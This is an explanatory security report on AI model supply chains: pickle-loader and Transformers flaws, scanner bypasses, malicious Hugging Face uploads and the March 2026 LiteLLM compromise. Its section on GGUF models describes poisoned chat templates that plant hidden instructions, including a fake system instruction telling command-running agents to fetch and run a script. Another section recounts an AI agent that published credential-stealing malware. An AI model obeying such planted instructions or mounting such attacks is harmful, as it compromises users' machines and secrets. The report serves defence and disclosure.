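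The flaw affected people who had followed PyTorch's advice and turned on the restricted loader in an older version. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), published on 18 April 2025, lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed. Version 2.6.0 also made the restricted loader the default. The list goes back to version 1.0.0, which did not have the option. Loading a stranger's file in a version that old is even more dangerous, because the loader has no restrictions.

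Another flaw in the restricted loader, CVE-2026-24747, which Zhou also found, became known in January 2026. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader did not properly check some instructions and the sizes a file declared, so a malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. This flaw did affect users who relied on the new default, until version 2.10.0 fixed it. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two of its releases as vulnerable.

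The restriction does not cover all of PyTorch's loading functions. In March 2026, the user ez-lbz reported in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (2026) that the loader for PyTorch's newer `.pt2` files could fall back to unrestricted pickle and had no setting to prevent this. The user had proposed a fix, but PyTorch's developers had not responded when the PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) recorded the flaw as CVE-2026-4538.

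### What PyTorch promises

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as released with PyTorch 2.6.0, states that "Pytorch models are programs". It advises users to run untrusted models in a sandbox and recommends safetensors as the safest format. It describes the restricted loader as secure "to our knowledge" but with a larger attack surface than safetensors.

Under the policy, the risks covered in its advice to users do not count as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. Anyscale and Anthropic took a similar position on Ray and MCP. But PyTorch's developers had described one mode as safe, so researchers could test that claim. When Zhou and Song showed it was false, the developers accepted the report and fixed the flaw. They could have dismissed the same attack on unrestricted pickle as intended behaviour.

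PyTorch's current documentation for *torch.load* is stricter than the old version. Although the restricted loader is now the default, the documentation includes a warning without exceptions: "Never load data from an untrusted source." This is prudent after two breaks of the restricted loader, but it is hard to follow on model hubs, where most models come from strangers. The older advice to use a sandbox is more practical, because a container without passwords or internet access limits the damage even if the loader has an undiscovered flaw.

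### Configuration files that name code

A model repository on Hugging Face usually contains the weights and a configuration file that describes the model's structure. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading models, reads this file and builds the model with the library's own code. If the design is too new for the library to support, the model's developer can include Python files in the repository and name them in the configuration.

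Transformers is supposed to run those files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true, and it is off by default. Turning it on means running a stranger's code, even if the weights are in safetensors. PyTorch has a similar feature, `torch.hub`, which used to download and run code from unfamiliar repositories with only a warning. Since PyTorch 2.11, it asks the user for confirmation first.

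In 2026, the security company Pluto Security found that a model could run code in Transformers with `trust_remote_code` switched off. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, to three decisions by the library's developers:

- Transformers copied every field of a downloaded configuration file into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use.
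- One of these internal fields determined which kernel the model would use. A kernel is a small program that speeds up the model's arithmetic on a GPU.
- If the field named a repository on Hugging Face, Transformers downloaded the kernel from it and ran the Python code inside without asking the user.

An attacker needed one repository with a harmless-looking model and another with the malicious code. The victim only had to load the model in the usual way. Transformers' developers had considered this risk, since the library discarded the public version of the field when it read a configuration, but it did not discard the internal version.

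### Who was exposed, and when they found out

Pluto Security reports that the flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's range is more likely to be right, because its researchers identified the change that introduced the faulty code in August 2025.

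Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. The `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, which is a better guide to how many machines were at risk. Pluto Security argues that the `kernels` requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it. It probably did both, because far fewer machines were exposed, but many of them were GPU servers, which often hold cloud passwords and valuable data. Pluto Security gives no example of an attacker using the flaw.

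Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026 through huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. Huntr's automated system closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024, so the researchers also contacted Hugging Face through GitHub. Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March, nine days after the first report.

Users learned much later why they should upgrade. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of routine kernel fixes, with no CVE or severity rating. The CVE followed on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) dates Pluto Security's public disclosure to 4 June. Withholding the details did little to protect users, because attackers could already read the public code change, titled "Fix kernels security issue". Nearly three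 months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

The new version blocks two internal fields. It also loads kernels only from Hugging Face's official collection unless the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. The second change matters more because it still works if somebody finds another way to name a malicious kernel. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields to a list of forbidden ones, since the developers may not foresee every dangerous field.

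A similar flaw became public on 3 June. OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) reports that when Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that finds matching points in two images, a configuration file in the model's repository could override the user's decision to leave `trust_remote_code` off. In both cases the option itself was sound, but Transformers let an untrusted file bypass it.

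Some configuration libraries run code by design. Hydra, an open-source library that many AI researchers use to manage experiments, can read the name of a Python class or function from a configuration file and call it. This is convenient when researchers write the file themselves, but if a program uses the feature on a downloaded file, the file's author can choose what code runs, much as with pickle.

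Other frameworks have also run code while loading a model. Cherny (2026), writing for the security company Cato Networks, reported that NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building AI models, ran an attacker's code without warning when a user imported a malicious model. The flaw, CVE-2025-33236, has a severity score of 7.8.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

Hugging Face scans pickle files and shows the results on each model's page. A typical scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they would call against a denylist of forbidden functions. The file passes if it calls none of the functions on the list.

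In September 2025, JFrog published advisories on three ways to bypass PickleScan, a widely used scanner that relies on a denylist. JFrog researcher David Cohen found flaws in both the denylist and how the scanner opened files.

| Flaw | Type of bypass | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10155 | Misleading file type | PickleScan relied on the file's extension and misread the contents |
| CVE-2025-10156 | Damaged archive | PickleScan stopped when it met a wrong checksum, although the file could still load |
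| CVE-2025-10157 | Gap in the denylist | A file could get past the check for dangerous functions |

All three flaws have a severity score of 9.3, according to The Hacker News (2025). In December, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) called them "zero-day" flaws, a term for flaws with no fix yet. But JFrog's September advisories, *XRAY-720936* (2025) and *XRAY-720938* (2025), had already listed 0.0.31 as the first safe version for the file-type and archive flaws.

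A complete denylist would not have stopped the file-type and archive bypasses, because the scanner read the file differently from the program that later loaded it and so never properly examined the malicious instructions. A restricted loader avoids this problem because the same program checks and runs each instruction.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often such tools fail. They collected 84 malicious pickle models, some real and some made for testing, and 252 harmless ones from Hugging Face. They tested two scanners and two restricted loaders, PyTorch's and their own, called PickleBall.

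| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed | Harmless models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist, without running the file | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Denylist, while the file runs | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | None |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | One allowlist for all models | None | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | A separate allowlist for each library | None | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

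Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its denylist. Three others fetched more code while running, which a tool that only reads the file cannot detect. ModelTracer checked for a few specific actions, such as opening a network connection, and did not flag model files that read or changed data on the disk. Some tools search for new bypasses automatically, such as Liu and colleagues' PickleCloak, which finds harmless-looking functions that an attacker can use to get past a denylist.

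The two restricted loaders stopped every malicious model, but Zhou and Song broke PyTorch's loader with a file made for that purpose. Most attackers who upload pickle files don't need anything so elaborate, so stopping their models does not prove that the loaders are unbreakable. Kellas and colleagues also note that an attacker might be able to do harm by combining functions that an allowlist permits, though they know of no such attack on these loaders.

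The restricted loader's 37.7% rejection rate is probably higher than the rate across the whole hub. All 95 rejected models came from four libraries, including Flair and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. The loader accepted every harmless model from the other 12 libraries. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would reject.

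PickleBall is designed to reduce these rejections by analysing the source code of the library that made the model. It identifies which classes and functions the library's models need, and permits only those. It loaded 46 of the 95 models that PyTorch's loader rejected, and slowed loading by a median of only about 2%. But the researchers had to edit the code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse it, so it is not yet a simple replacement for PyTorch's loader.

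### Why pickle is still common

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 repositories on Hugging Face that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 44.9% of them, and 21% of models were available only in pickle. These pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. The figures are now well over a year old and leave out the many less popular repositories.

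Developers still use pickle partly out of habit. Most build models with PyTorch, and its standard save function still writes pickle. Converting a model to another format can also fail or cause compatibility problems. Even after a successful conversion, developers often keep the pickle file so that older programs keep working, and a user may load that file by mistake.

Developers who use other people's models have put little pressure on publishers to change. Nguyen and colleagues studied code that used models already flagged as unsafe and found no common pattern of checking where the model came from. Many developers relied on the default settings or switched protections off.

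Pickle files can also reappear in fine-tuned versions of a model whose developer has stopped using the format. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their weights in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three with an added pickle file that records the training settings. Users who only want to run the model do not need that file and can skip downloading it.

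## Malicious and flagged models on Hugging Face

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, which hosted about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026. The company scans uploaded files and labels those that look unsafe, but a labelled file usually stays available for download. Hugging Face removes models it agrees are malicious, often after outside researchers report them. Many software projects refer to labelled models, most of which are probably harmless. Some malicious uploads in 2026 reached users without a label.

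### The label and the takedown

Several scanners check each file, and Hugging Face shows their results separately, so a visitor may see different verdicts on the same file. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a screenshot of the results for one malicious model. Protect AI's scanner and the antivirus program ClamAV had found no problem, and Hugging Face's own pickle scanner had apparently not recognised the file as a pickle.

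Hugging Face's "unsafe" label does not block downloads. On 5 May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a model that anyone could still download even though Hugging Face had already flagged it as unsafe. The model's files ran commands when loaded, looked for sensitive data on the machine and contacted outside servers.

When Hugging Face takes down a model, it disables the whole repository, but this can happen months after the model was uploaded. The security company ReversingLabs found two models that gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine, and Hugging Face then removed them. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that they had apparently been online for more than eight months. A takedown stops only new downloads from Hugging Face, so copies remain on users' disks, in container images and on other hubs.

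If Hugging Face blocked every flagged file, it would also block many harmless ones. ReversingLabs explains that PickleScan's "unsafe" label means only that a file contains a function on the scanner's denylist. A legitimate model may need the same function.

Even files that run hidden code often come from researchers. JFrog found roughly 100 of them in 2024, and most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024). People also mistake such demonstrations for malicious files. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte file as suspicious. The file's author replied that it demonstrated a bug in a program for reading GGUF models, as its description explained. The user admitted not having checked and apologised.

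### How many projects refer to flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues searched other people's work for the 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They checked public GitHub code for the models' exact names and used Hugging Face's records to find fine-tuned versions of the models and Spaces (user apps hosted on Hugging Face) that ran them.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | What they found |
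|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned versions | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

Most of the 185 packages are container images, which people may run without knowing which models their software uses. The 419 derived models had 22,963 downloads in total.

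A file may name a model that the program never loads, for example in a list of options or in code that nobody runs. The flagged model with the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software. But the search also missed private projects and programs that assemble the model's name at runtime, so the true number of users could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

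To see what developers do with the models, the researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. Some programs passed the model's name straight to a loading function, while others stored it in a variable or sent it through a helper function first. Some checked a condition before loading, but only to determine things like which model to use or whether a copy was already on the disk. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the file's hash or its creator.

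The researchers then narrowed the search to places where code loads a flagged model in a way that could expose the code to that model's weakness. They found 554 such places in five frameworks and judged 553 of them unsafe. Of these, 272 used a function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard against malicious pickle files, and 261 had a safeguard available but left it out or turned it off. In 48 places, the code explicitly allowed the model's repository to supply Python code.

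This is better evidence of exposure than the 21,313 references, but 553 is probably too high. The researchers counted a call to PyTorch's loading function as unsafe if it did not mention `weights_only`. PyTorch has used the restricted loader by default since version 2.6, so some of these programs are protected if they run on that version or later.

### A sentiment classifier in 449 repositories

The researchers' main example is distilbert-student, a model with over 655,000 downloads that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when loaded. The researchers found 594 references to it in 449 repositories, five of which publish container images that include it. It also appears in 82 Spaces.

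One of the projects is Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office work. The researchers note that its Hugging Face plugin uses the model and that the project publishes container images built from this code. But the file they cite is written in TypeScript, which has no standard way to open a PyTorch pickle. The plugin probably sends text to a copy of the model running elsewhere, in which case the pickle file never reaches the user's machine. Some of the Spaces do load the model directly.

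Other developers have fine-tuned distilbert-student into 24 further models, which have been downloaded a total of 11,925 times. Only four of the 24 have moved to safetensors. The rest have probably inherited only the file format, though several trigger warnings about their pickle files and the researchers suggest that the weakness may have spread to them. A developer who fine-tunes a model loads the original file, trains the weights and saves them to a new file, so malicious instructions in the original would run on that developer's machine but would not normally end up in the new file.

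The study describes nothing harmful that distilbert-student does, although one passage calls it a confirmed malicious artifact. The model is a popular classifier with a reported possible weakness but no known attack, so the label is more likely a false alarm.

### Whether the label changes anyone's behaviour

Hugging Face's label documents less than a VEX statement, which concerns a particular product. The label applies to a file and does not account for how a given program will load it. A developer who uses a flagged model has not formally accepted a risk and may not know that there is one.

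Nguyen and colleagues regard the wide use of flagged models as evidence that warnings alone do not work. Their counts can't establish this, because developers may have added many of the references to these models before they were flagged, and the researchers did not compare flagged models with similar unlabeled ones. About 78% of the flagged models never appear in public code on GitHub, but this doesn't show that the label deterred anyone, since developers ignore most models on Hugging Face.

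A simpler reason to expect little effect is that the label is on a web page, which programs don't open when they download models. A developer who copies a model's name from a tutorial may never see the page. For ordinary Python packages, tools such as pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot warn developers about dependencies with known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues found no equally mature tool for models.

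They propose putting the warning into the function that downloads the model. Many frameworks, including Keras and Ultralytics, download models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so one change would reach all their users. A warning there would help, but developers would soon learn to dismiss it if most flagged models were as harmless as distilbert-student seems to be. Hugging Face would do better to separate files that can run code from files in which somebody has found an attack, so that it could warn about the first kind and refuse to deliver the second.

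### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. The repository, from an account called Open-OSS, posed as Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had recently released. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including its link to OpenAI's documentation, but changed the instructions to have users download the repository and run a script.

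The script first displayed fake training output. Then a function whose name suggested a file integrity check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and files with server credentials. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without an error message.

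The attack relied on a script that users started by hand, so it did not need pickle or a flaw in the software that loads models. Using only safetensors would not have protected them. The command came from another website, so the attackers could replace it at any time without changing the repository.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Nobody knows how many real people ran the script. The attackers probably wanted the high numbers because users who know nothing else about a model take its popularity as a sign that others have checked it.

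Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script under a different account. Their owner had uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before the discovery, and named several after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

### A trojan hidden behind the weights

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts. They used GGUF files, which cannot run code just by being loaded. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or for use in hacking, so they attracted people who could not expect to find such models on a large company's page.

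Two of them came from an account called Mir2k and combined two tricks. The first was to attach a Windows program after the weights. A GGUF file begins with a table of where each part of the model is stored. Programs that run the model read only those parts, so it still worked normally. A safetensors file can't hide data this way, because its loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end.

The second trick used the chat template, a small program inside the model file that formats the conversation for the model. Mir2k's template added an instruction that the user could not see, which made the model begin every answer with a command. Chatting with the model did no harm by itself, but if the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, and it mined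 cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

The other three models, from the account timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands on their user's computer. When the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent that obeyed would have run the script without the user copying anything. Nobody could recover the script, so what it did is unknown, according to a Russian news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026).

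Security researchers had already demonstrated malware hidden in model weights in 2021 and poisoned chat templates in 2025. Düzgün found no earlier public report of attackers combining a template with a program attached to the file. Templates are also a risk outside GGUF, since models in safetensors and PyTorch formats store them in a separate file.

The title of Düzgün's report overstates the damage. The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, but Düzgün acknowledges that this isn't the number of people who downloaded them, and it doesn't show how many were harmed. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to Mir2k's two models. Mir2k added the malicious template only on 26 November, one day before the count, and earlier copies contained the trojan but nothing to start it. Even people with the new template had to run the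 command themselves.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. On the same day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another hub, Ollama, was still offering one of timdedid's models, with 173 downloads. KIberblick's staff compared checksums and found the file was identical to one Düzgün had analysed. Hub operators could block such copies by sharing the checksums of files they remove, though an attacker could change the checksum by altering a single byte.

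### A credential stealer published by an AI agent

On 24 November, two days before Düzgün's scan, JFrog found a fake model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that an AI agent had published. JFrog described the case in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. One of the attack's methods used the model's configuration file, which pointed to Python files in the repository. Loading the model with `trust_remote_code` turned on ran those files before the program read any weights. They collected passwords and keys from the machine and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where the traffic would look like normal use.

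Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the uploading machine, apparently as a test. It published the agent's own secrets, including an API key and a database password. JFrog could tell from these that the agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and used ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing how well organisations withstand attacks. An ARTEX operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. Its author has since withdrawn the code, but people had already made more than 12,000 copies.

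Five hours after the first upload, the account changed its name and published another model, this time without weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence that the code had sent back data from a real victim.

This attack was clumsy, and Hugging Face dealt with it quickly. But takedowns are less useful against an agent that can publish a new version within hours, and some attackers already plan for takedowns. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that at the end of November, attackers created thousands of Spaces that advertised cheating tools for the game Roblox and led visitors to password-stealing software. Hugging Face has disabled the 3,501 Spaces that JFrog counted. JFrog's researchers think the attackers expected each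 batch to last only a couple of days and had the next one ready.

### Five malicious models or 16,977

Düzgün's scan on 26 November covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, adds that 226,310 of them contained GGUF files. Five malicious models is a tiny share of either number:

5 / 3,273,389 ≈ 1.5 per million repositories

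5 / 226,310 ≈ 22 per million GGUF repositories

The share of models flagged by Protect AI is thousands of times higher. Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025 and flagged 16,977 models by January 2026. These counts are from different dates, so they don't give an exact rate, but it is probably around 1%, or 10,000 per million.

The two results are compatible because Düzgün and Protect AI counted different things. Düzgün counted GGUF models with evidence of an attack, such as a hidden trojan or an instruction to download a script. Protect AI flagged models in many formats, mostly because they could run code or contained operations that an attacker might abuse.

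False alarms alone could account for as many flags as Protect AI's 16,977. ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, wrongly rejected about 6.3% of the harmless pickle models in the test by Kellas and colleagues. At that rate, 267,000 harmless pickle models, equal to only about 8% of the repositories on Hugging Face, would produce that many flags. This is a rough calculation because Kellas and colleagues did not choose their models to represent the whole hub, but it shows why the number of flags is a poor measure of the number of attacks.

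Five also undercounts the malicious models on Hugging Face. Düzgün's tool checks GGUF files for poisoned templates and hidden data, so it would not detect a malicious pickle file or a script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter. The scan covered only one day. By then, Hugging Face had long since removed the fake Privacy Filter, and it had disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories two days earlier. Nobody has published a count of malicious uploads that covers a whole year and all formats.

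### Names that change hands

The address of a Hugging Face model consists of an account name and a model name. Users tend to trust this address, and attackers exploit that trust. The Open-OSS account used an official-sounding name. According to the Hong Kong journalist 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, Mir2k took the names of popular models before their release so that people searching for them would find the malicious version first.

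In 2025, researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, described an attack that reuses the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts. When a developer deletes their account, its name can become available again. An attacker can then register the name and upload a malicious model under the old address. Programs that still refer to that address will download the attacker's model, even if their developers checked the original carefully and the code has not changed.

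Pinning a revision protects against attackers who take over abandoned model names. Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository and identifies every revision by a long hash. Normally a program requests a model by its address alone and gets the newest revision, but a developer can also specify a hash so that the program accepts only that revision. The attacker's new repository has a different history, so a request for the old revision fails. The program stops working, which is much safer than running the attacker's model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Hugging Face recommends pinning in its documentation but doesn't require it.

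Pinning a bad revision does not make it safe. Someone who pinned one of Mir2k's models before 26 November would have avoided the malicious template, but the file would still have contained the trojan. Pinning also does not prove who made a model, which requires a digital signature.

Pinning a model to a specific revision also does not cover code fetched from elsewhere. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its command from another website, so users of the same revision could have received different commands. The flaw that Pluto Security found in Transformers had a similar effect, because the malicious kernel came from a second repository that the attacker could update separately.

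Pinning a model to a specific commit hash also delays fixes. If a developer replaces a pickle file with safetensors, programs pinned to the earlier revision keep downloading the pickle until somebody updates the hash. Companies that depend on a model can test a revision, pin it and keep their own copy in case the original disappears. They then have to follow security news about the model themselves, because Hugging Face can disable a repository but cannot remove a copy from a company's server.

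## The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. These versions appeared under the real name of a package that people install 15 to 20 million times a week, whereas attackers on Hugging Face had mostly used new accounts and borrowed names. The attackers had stolen LiteLLM's publishing credential from its build pipeline, the automatic jobs that test, package and release the code. One of those jobs ran a security scanner that the attackers had poisoned five days earlier.

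### Why a gateway holds valuable keys

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 language-model services in one common format, so a developer can switch from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's without rewriting the code that sends the requests. As a gateway, it stores the keys for every provider an organisation uses. A thief could use those keys to run up costs on the organisation's accounts, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. The machine running LiteLLM often also holds cloud logins and database passwords.

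Many people run LiteLLM without choosing it. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) lists LangChain and CrewAI, two popular frameworks for building AI applications, among the tools that depend on it. A developer who installed such a framework on 24 March could have received a poisoned LiteLLM release as a transitive dependency.

### From a security scanner to PyPI

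Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces Trivy's compromise to an automated job on GitHub. The job ran code from pull requests, which anyone can submit, and gave that code access to the project's secrets. The attackers used the job to steal an access token and take over the repository.

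On 19 March the attackers released a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4. They also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made job that other projects add to their pipelines, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). A tag is a movable label, so a pipeline configured to use an old, trusted version by one of these tags received the attackers' code.

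The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, used each set of stolen credentials to reach the next project. From 20 March, a self-spreading program stole publishing tokens for npm, the main JavaScript registry, and used them to release poisoned versions of the packages they covered. On 23 March the group reached Checkmarx, another maker of security scanners.

LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest version of Trivy on every run without verifying the download. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. All the pipeline's jobs shared one environment, which contained the long-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it did not need them.

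The attackers used the stolen credential to upload their versions directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, and The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that GitHub had no matching releases.

### How long the packages were available

Accounts of the attack differ on how long people could install the two versions. Dholakia and Jaffer put it at about 40 minutes. NHS Digital (2026) gives 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, or just under three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks new installations.

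PyPI's figure is the most reliable because its staff carried out the quarantine. The 40-minute figure cannot be right, since PyPI received the first complaint only after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI published durations rather than clock times, so two of the times below assume that it started counting at 10:39. If it counted from the second upload, both times are 13 minutes later.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
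|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload 1.82.8 |
| 11:15 | An automatic scanner run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) flags 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | Researchers at the company FutureSearch discover the attack |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first of 13 reports from users |
| 12:44 | The attackers flood the GitHub thread about the attack with spam and close it |
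| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
| 16:00 | By this time, PyPI and LiteLLM's developers have deleted both versions |
| 16:15 | The advisory enters Python's vulnerability database |

Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) is the source for the times of the second upload, the discovery and the spam. Anyone checking old logs should use a wider window than PyPI's. Dholakia and Jaffer advise reviewing every installation up to 16:00, and a company that keeps its own package cache could have kept installing a poisoned copy after PyPI removed it.

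### What the malware took

Both versions searched the machine for anything that would give access to other systems, and collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to servers, settings files, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. They encrypted this data so that only the attackers could read it and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. They also left behind a program that checked for new instructions about every 50 minutes. If the machine had enough access to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers together), the malware tried to install itself on every machine in the cluster.

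In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. In 1.82.8, it also ran whenever Python started, even for a program that had nothing to do with LiteLLM. A team that installed 1.82.8 could therefore have been compromised even if it never used LiteLLM.

This second trigger exposed the attack. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, a bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch noticed the attack after such a crash in the code editor Cursor. The crash certainly brought people to the package faster, but Trend Micro probably goes too far in arguing that nobody would have noticed a better-written version, because OpenSSF's scanner had flagged the package half an hour earlier.

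### Downloads, victims and the figure of 2,500

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions. An early report, InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), gave a figure of 40,000. PyPI normally serves about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the 152 minutes. By comparing this with the download count, PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations took the newest version. Some downloads were repeats, so the number of affected machines is smaller than 119,000 by an unknown amount.

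Comparitech wrote in March that the attackers were believed to have stolen around 500,000 credentials, but gave no source. The best-known figure appeared in August. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the attack as "impacting over 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines globally".

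The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces both numbers to two security companies that analysed files the attackers had collected. CloudSEK examined about 434,000 files and found potential exposure at more than 2,500 organisations. Hudson Rock described an archive of 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were copies of data from build machines, and linked these to 2,488 corporate domains. The 434,000 figure therefore counts files, not pipelines. Hudson Rock's figures average about 48 copies per domain, because one organisation may run many builds and one build may produce several files.

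The companies matched files to the 2,500 organisations using clues such as machine names and web domains. A match means that an organisation's data was probably in the attackers' hands, but it does not establish that they used the data to enter the organisation's systems. Determining whether they did requires the organisation's own logs.

Some of these organisations may never have installed LiteLLM. Datadog reports that the poisoned Trivy action copied the memory of build machines. This fits Hudson Rock's description of the files better than the behaviour of the LiteLLM malware does. The figure may therefore include victims from TeamPCP's whole campaign.

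Even so, the archive is stronger evidence of harm than the download count. Removing the package in March did not disable the keys that the attackers had already copied. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the stolen keys still worked in August, according to 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026).

### Why scans and component lists gave no warning

On the morning of 24 March, Python's vulnerability database, which scanners use, had no entry for LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. OSV (2026) published one at 16:15 UTC, about three hours after the quarantine, so scans could only find malware that was already installed.

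OpenSSF's finding came much sooner but seems to have reached few people. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), a public database record of the attack, dates the finding to 11:15 but shows that the database of malicious packages did not import it until two days later.

An SBOM would have accurately listed "litellm 1.82.8", the newest version from the official registry, under the right name, but that entry would not have shown that the release was poisoned. Once an advisory exists, a company can search its SBOMs for affected products instead of inspecting every machine. SBOMs help less with build machines, many of which exist for only a few minutes and leave no list behind.

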